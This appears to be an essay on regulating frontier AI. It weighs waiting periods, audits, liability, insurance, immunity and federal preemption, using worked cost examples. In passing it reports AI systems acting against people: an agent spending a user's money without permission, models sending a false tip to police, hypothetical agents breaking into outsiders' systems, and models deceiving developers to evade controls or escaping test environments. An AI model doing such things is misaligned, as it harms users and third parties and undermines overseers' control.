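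The speed limit is a waiting period meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better one, faster and faster. Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help develop the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and has delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Such a wait applies while the model is still inside the company, whereas a test before public release would come too late to stop the model from helping to develop the next one. A regulator could easily count the days, but it would have to define "much stronger". It would also have to find out whether staff were already using the model, which evaluators inside the company could check.

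Terry (2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*) reports in the conservative magazine National Review that Amodei's proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, supports many of them but thinks even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate (2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a legislative framework on 7 October 2026. According to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write measurable standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would cover cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; automated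 self-improvement; and agents that escape secure test environments. NIST would also write specialised standards for open-source models and update all the standards regularly. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards.

That last condition makes Cantwell's framework stricter than the state laws. An audit that finds a problem would stop a release, which would give auditors much more power and developers more reason to look for lenient ones. The framework is a set of principles, not yet a bill, and it leaves hard questions to NIST, such as how small a chance of catastrophe would be acceptable. States, companies and the White House are pursuing separate efforts without coordinating them (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Federal legislation has mostly stalled, but Democrats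 take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) reports that Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress. The article argues that the bill's definitions would cover systems already in use.

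A permanent ban is much harder to justify than a delay. Suppose superintelligent AI would be worth $1 trillion a year to society. At a 5% discount rate, giving it up forever costs $20 trillion. Even eliminating the risk of a $16 trillion disaster would not justify that, but lowering the chance of human extinction by 1 in 4,000 could. A permanent ban therefore makes sense mainly to people who take extinction seriously and doubt that further research could reduce the risk enough. A ban that ends when researchers meet some safety condition is a delay, and costs much less if they can meet it.

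### Objections and replies

Developers know more about their own models than regulators do, so a regulator may require the wrong precautions. This is a serious objection to detailed standards, but a weaker one to a delay or a test, because the regulator needs only a rough estimate of the risk to impose those. In the example with a $16 trillion loss, the regulator has to decide only whether the risk is above 1 in 800. Amodei's embedded evaluators and Guerreiro and colleagues' trials would also give regulators information they lack now.

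Rules also go out of date. Congress might take two years to pass a standard for models that developers will replace in six months. Cantwell would address this by having NIST update the standards, which is quicker than amending a law but gives unelected officials more power over the industry. A waiting period goes out of date more slowly because it isn't tied to a particular technology, except in its definition of a stronger model.

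Compliance costs can protect established companies from competitors. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue but 0.04% for one with $50 billion. A revenue threshold like the ones in the state laws reduces the burden on small companies, but it exempts a small company with a dangerous model. A government could instead do the testing at public expense.

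Critics also distrust the people proposing the rules. David Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. This is more an argument for having a government write and enforce the rules than against having rules. A waiting period for much stronger models would also hurt the leading company most, because the others could use the time to catch up.

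Companies that operate nationally complain about having to follow different rules in each state. Juan Londono's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute about Cantwell's framework, argues that a federal law should override state laws because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Which approach is better depends partly on how good the federal rule is. If a single federal standard missed a danger, no state could correct it, and for a catastrophe that mistake could do far more harm than duplicate paperwork.

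Uncertainty about future rules can discourage useful innovation. Gans cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. The study concerned liability, so it doesn't show that rules set in advance do more damage than lawsuits. A clear rule might discourage innovation less, because a company would know before investing what it had to do.

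The last objection is that rules will push dangerous work abroad. Suppose a model developed at home carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, a new rule would cut this to 0.5%, and the risk would be 2% if the same work moved to a country with no rules. The rule still reduces the overall risk if less than a third of the work moves. Governments can also make moving less attractive. The EU applies its duties to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever it trained the model, so a company that leaves must still comply to keep its European customers. This doesn't affect companies that never sell there. Amodei would combine domestic rules with US export controls on AI chips and negotiations with China, and he argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If its lead shrank, more of the work might move, and an international agreement would matter more than the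 details of any one country's rules.

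## Combining instruments so that one does not undo another

A government can usually combine instruments. American drug companies must test a medicine before they sell it, and patients can still sue them afterwards. A legislature could likewise require an AI developer to test its models, hold insurance and pay for accidents. But some instruments weaken others. If insurance costs the same however careful a developer is, it can remove the developer's financial incentive to avoid lawsuits. Fear of lawsuits can also stop a developer from reporting an incident.

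Shavell's reason for combining liability with a safety standard was that some firms can't pay for the harm they do and others never face a suit. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) gives another reason, which is that even a rich firm whose victims always sue may not know how much care a court will demand.

### When nobody knows what a court will require

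In one model, a firm under a negligence rule decides how much to spend on care before it learns the legal standard. Its guess is right on average, but the uncertainty gives it reasons to spend both too much and too little. A little extra care makes the court less likely to find the firm careless, which could save it the entire damages. But a firm that takes too little care may also avoid liability, so it considers only part of the harm it might cause.

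In Shavell's example, a firm that could do $100,000 of harm should spend about $92 on care, which makes the chance of an accident 1 in 10,000. Suppose the firm is unsure how much care a court will require and expects the standard to follow a bell curve centred on $92. If the standard deviation is $3, the firm spends about $94, slightly too much. If it is $20, the firm spends about $89, and an accident is a third more likely than it should be. The incentives to spend too much and too little cancel out at a standard deviation of about $8.

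Kolstad and colleagues contrasted car accidents, where courts have long experience, with genetic engineering, which was then new. AI is closer to genetic engineering, since few precedents show how much testing a court would expect of developers.

A rule set in advance can correct the shortfall. If a regulator requires the uncertain firm to spend at least $82, the firm knows that no court will accept less. It then rates its chance of losing a lawsuit higher and raises its spending from $89 to the right amount, $92. Requiring $92 would raise its spending to about $95. The best minimum is therefore lower than the right level of care, because liability leads the firm to spend the rest. For the firm that already spends $94, a rule would either change nothing or make it overspend more.

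Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, pointed out a gap in the proof, which assumes that a firm that loses in court pays average damages, although courts might be strictest in the cases with the most harm. The results hold if the damages and the probability of an accident don't depend on what makes a court strict, as in the example.

*On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Schmitz, 2000) makes a more serious objection, which is that the regulator in this model could require $92 and abolish liability, so the model gives no reason to keep lawsuits. Schmitz found that if courts raise damages to make up for victims who don't sue, one instrument alone is always at least as good as both when all firms are equally rich, but using both can help when some firms are rich and others poor. In that case the rule controls the poor firms,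 and liability makes some of the rich ones do more. This fits AI agents, where a developer worth billions may supply thousands of deployers that have almost no assets.

### Whether obeying a rule should protect a firm in court

The $82 rule works only because a firm that obeys it can still lose in court. If obeying the rule were a complete defence, the firm would spend only $82, and an accident would be almost three times as likely as it should be. The regulator would then have to set the rule at $92 and know the right figure for every firm. Kolstad and colleagues wrote in 1987 that no court accepted compliance with an agency's standard as a complete defence to negligence.

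The law can treat breaking a safety rule as proof of carelessness but obeying it as only evidence of care. This gives the firm a strong reason to obey and some reason to do more. It also keeps liability as a safeguard in case the regulator sets the rule too low, which would be lost if obeying the rule were a complete defence.

Complying with a rule makes more sense as a complete defence to liability where a regulator has examined the exact precaution in dispute and knows more about it than a jury could. Even then, the defence should cover only the risk that the rule addresses. A developer whose model passed a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons has not shown that its agents won't break into booking systems. A developer should also lose the defence if it hid relevant evidence from the regulator.

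A safety rule can also help victims in court. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests that courts presume a developer liable if an injury resulted from its failure to follow published reliability methods or industry best practice. The developer could avoid liability by showing that it had complied with the applicable standards or, if none existed, had kept reasonable safeguards in place.

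### Warnings that move the blame to the user

In February 2025, OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his permission. He had logged the agent into his grocery account and walked away from the computer. If OpenAI had told users to watch the agent at all times, it could have argued that he was partly to blame. A disclosure duty can weaken liability in this way, and the size of the effect depends on where the victim lives. The table uses Haykel's count of state rules and assumes a user loses $10,000. South Dakota has its own rule.

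| User's share of the blame | Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, DC | 10 states | 23 states | 12 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Nothing | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| 50% | Nothing | Nothing | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 60% | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | $4,000 |

A legislature that requires warnings could keep them from weakening liability by adding that a warning does not by itself put the user at fault. This rule suits consumers, who rarely read the notices, but it would go too far in protecting a business that ignored a clear and specific instruction.

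### Immunity in return for audits or openness

Haykel calls ordinary liability the "stick", no-fault compensation funds the "net", and immunity in return for safety measures the "carrot". Two bills from 2025 use the carrot. California's SB 813 would let the attorney general charter private organisations to audit developers that volunteer, and certified developers would gain a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would protect developers when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their systems. In return, developers would have to publish details of each system's training data, limitations and known failures, and they would lose the protection if they acted recklessly or fraudulently.

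The argument for granting developers immunity in exchange for an audit is that a developer that doesn't fear lawsuits can be open about its problems. But immunity also removes a reason to solve them. Suppose a developer expects to pay $8 million a year in damages, and a $3 million precaution would cut that by $5 million. If it is liable, it takes the precaution. If it can get immunity through a $2 million audit, it does that instead and skips the precaution unless the auditor insists on it. A safer developer that expects to pay only $1 million in damages would not pay for the audit, so the bargain attracts the firms that expect to pay the most.

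Haykel doubts that auditors would be strict, because they would compete for developers' business and the attorney general might lack the expertise to notice outdated methods. He also worries that developers who are reckless or short of money would not volunteer for audits. The RISE Act has a different weakness. If a doctor injures a patient by relying on a faulty AI system, the patient could claim only from the doctor, who can't repair the system.

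Haykel describes three narrower liability shields. One protects developers only in a particular setting, as the RISE Act does. Another caps damages. The third blocks claims from users and businesses that agreed to a contract but still lets third parties sue. The third is the most promising for business customers, who can negotiate a lower price in return. It would be a mistake to apply it to children or to anyone who underestimates the risk.

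A shield could also cover only the report. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to report an incident, reporting cost $20 million and silence cost $10.5 million on average. Suppose $12 million of the $20 million comes from plaintiffs using the report as evidence. If the law barred that use, reporting would cost $8 million and the developer would report. Victims could still sue with other evidence, so the developer would keep most of its incentive to prevent the next incident.

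The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft, would require audits of AI models. It would also give the auditors immunity, so nobody could claim compensation from them for losses caused by a model they had audited, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Few auditors would accept the job without some protection, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But full immunity leaves the fear of losing their licence as their main reason to be thorough. An exception for reckless audits would give them a stronger reason to be careful.

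No-fault funds, like insurance, can weaken the incentive to be careful. The US vaccine injury programme has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s without requiring proof of fault. If AI developers paid into a similar fund at a flat rate, being careful would not lower their contributions. Haykel suggests copying the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from the polluter.

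### Federal law and state law

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Great American AI Act would preempt much less, barring states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. State laws on the use of AI, general laws and common law remedies such as negligence suits would survive.

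That last exception matters most for safety, because if Congress displaced negligence suits too, developers would have no reason to do more than the federal rules required, just as if compliance were a complete defence. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on general laws, so the draft would probably not have stopped it.

The federal rules would mainly displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum. They would be weaker than the state laws in some ways. Developers would have 15 days to report most incidents, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and would not have to report a model that deceived them to evade their controls. The federal rules would be stronger in other ways, since developers would have to report some incidents even if nobody was harmed, and losses would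 not have to come from a single incident to count as catastrophic.

The line between developing and using a model is also hard to draw. FPF expects that a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would survive. If the law required companies to train or test their chatbots differently before release, a court might decide that it regulated development.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a "federal ceiling". A ceiling does the most damage when Congress is slow to correct its errors. The draft's three-year limit reduces that danger, but its federal audit duties would lapse at the same time. States would then have to resume enforcing laws that developers had ignored for three years.

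Senate negotiators discussed a different package in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would create a duty to design the most advanced models so as to prevent catastrophes, let the government block unsafe releases and override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text, so it was unclear whether victims could sue for breach of the duty. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

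### Whether compulsory insurance weakens other rules

Insurance may weaken the incentives that other instruments create. A lesser danger is that a legislature that has required insurance will see less need to regulate, because it expects insurers to do the inspecting. Car insurance suggests that this need not happen, because the states that made it compulsory still have speed limits and driving tests.

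The developer in the earlier insurance example would not spend $30 million on a precaution if it had full cover at a flat price. A safety rule can restore the incentive. If the developer faced a 40% chance of a $100 million fine for skipping the precaution, it would expect to lose $40 million and would pay for the precaution instead. But if its policy also covered fines, it would again lose nothing by skipping it. A law that requires insurance should therefore forbid insurers to cover penalties for breaking safety rules.

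Safety rules can weaken the incentive that insurance gives developers to reduce risk. An insurer that charges every compliant developer the same premium saves the cost of inspections, but developers then get no discount for exceeding the rule. Requiring insurance adds most to a safety rule when insurers check something the regulator doesn't.

### Existing law instead of new rules

The Trump administration argues that existing liability law will keep AI safe without new rules. *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be liable for what they build. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, takes a similar view. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent accused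 the AI companies of warning of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking for a "liability shield". He held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and said the companies could slow down whenever they liked.

Bessent is right that a government should not excuse developers from paying for harm in return for obeying its rules. Dario Amodei's September essay, which prompted the exchange, asked for binding safety standards, and Congress could pass those without limiting anyone's right to sue. Complying with a standard protects a developer from liability only if the law makes compliance a defence.

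Liability is also weakest in the case Bessent chose, because nobody would be left to sue. His remark about slowing down assumes that companies want to slow down, but a company that expects the winner to take most of the market may consider the cost of a possible lawsuit small.

Lawyers doubt that existing law reaches autonomous agents even when the harm is small. Apart from the problem of proving intent under the hacking law, few precedents establish how careful developers must be or who pays when a user's instructions contributed to the harm, according to Eastland. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told her it is unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models. Cases about driver-assistance systems are only a limited guide because many AI agents have nobody watching them. In those cases, courts and prosecutors often blamed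 the driver for not paying attention, and the first jury verdict against a carmaker over a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot came only in August 2025, according to Haykel.

These doubts matter even to someone who prefers lawsuits to regulation, because firms can become less careful when they are very unsure what courts will demand, and a modest minimum rule can correct that. The administration has moved slightly in that direction. On 9 October, after Anthropic revealed that its models had sent a false tip to the police, the administration's Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. This resembles a disclosure duty, but the group set no deadline in days and no penalty.

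### One agent and three classes of victim

Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets sells an AI agent that handles email, bookings and payments for 2 million people and small firms. Each year, one user in 100 loses $40 on a purchase they didn't approve. Fifty times a year, an agent working for a small firm with only $50,000 in assets breaks into an outsider's system and does $200,000 of damage, and half of the victims find out who was responsible. There is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that somebody turns the agents against hospitals and power grids, causing $500 billion of damage.

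| | User harm | Third-party harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm a year | $800,000 | $10 million | $50 million |
| Precaution | Asking before each payment | Limiting what the agent can reach | Testing before each release |
| Cost a year | $200,000 | $3 million | $10 million |
| Harm prevented | $720,000 | $8 million | $25 million |
| Saving to the developer and its customers under ordinary liability | Nothing, as nobody sues over $40 | $1 million | $250,000 |
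| Added instrument | Automatic refunds | Joint liability for the developer | Required testing, with a 20% chance of a $100 million fine for skipping it |
| Saving with the added instrument | $720,000 | $4 million | About $20 million |

Under ordinary liability, the developer has too little reason to take any of the three precautions. With the added instruments, it takes all three, spending $13.2 million to prevent $33.7 million of expected harm. A duty to keep logs of what each agent did would strengthen the second instrument. If it raised the share of outsiders who can identify who was responsible from half to 80%, the saving would rise from $4 million to $6.4 million.

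Small changes could undo this. If passing the required tests were a complete defence to every claim, the developer would stop limiting what the agent can reach, and society would lose a net $5 million a year. If the developer had to ask before each payment and could then blame users for any payment they approved, it might ask so often that people approved without reading. Refunds should therefore not depend on whether the user approved the payment, except in cases of fraud.

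If the law also required each small firm to insure against a $200,000 break-in, the insurer and the developer would both be responsible for the same loss. This overlap adds little cost when the insurer can recover its payment from whoever was at fault, but insurers would have to set aside money for thousands of policies that one bug could trigger together. Compulsory insurance for customers would add little here because this developer can pay. It is worth adding mainly where a developer is poor or beyond the reach of the courts.

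Losses can also exceed the insurance. If one bug caused 100,000 break-ins in a week, the loss would be $20 billion. Even with $2 billion of compulsory insurance, the developer could pay only $7 billion, or 35%, so the harm to third parties would have become catastrophic. The required tests should look for such a bug, but they would do so only if the law counts many small losses from one cause as a single catastrophe. After the $500 billion disaster, victims would collect at most $7 billion, or 1.4% of their losses, unless the government paid the rest.
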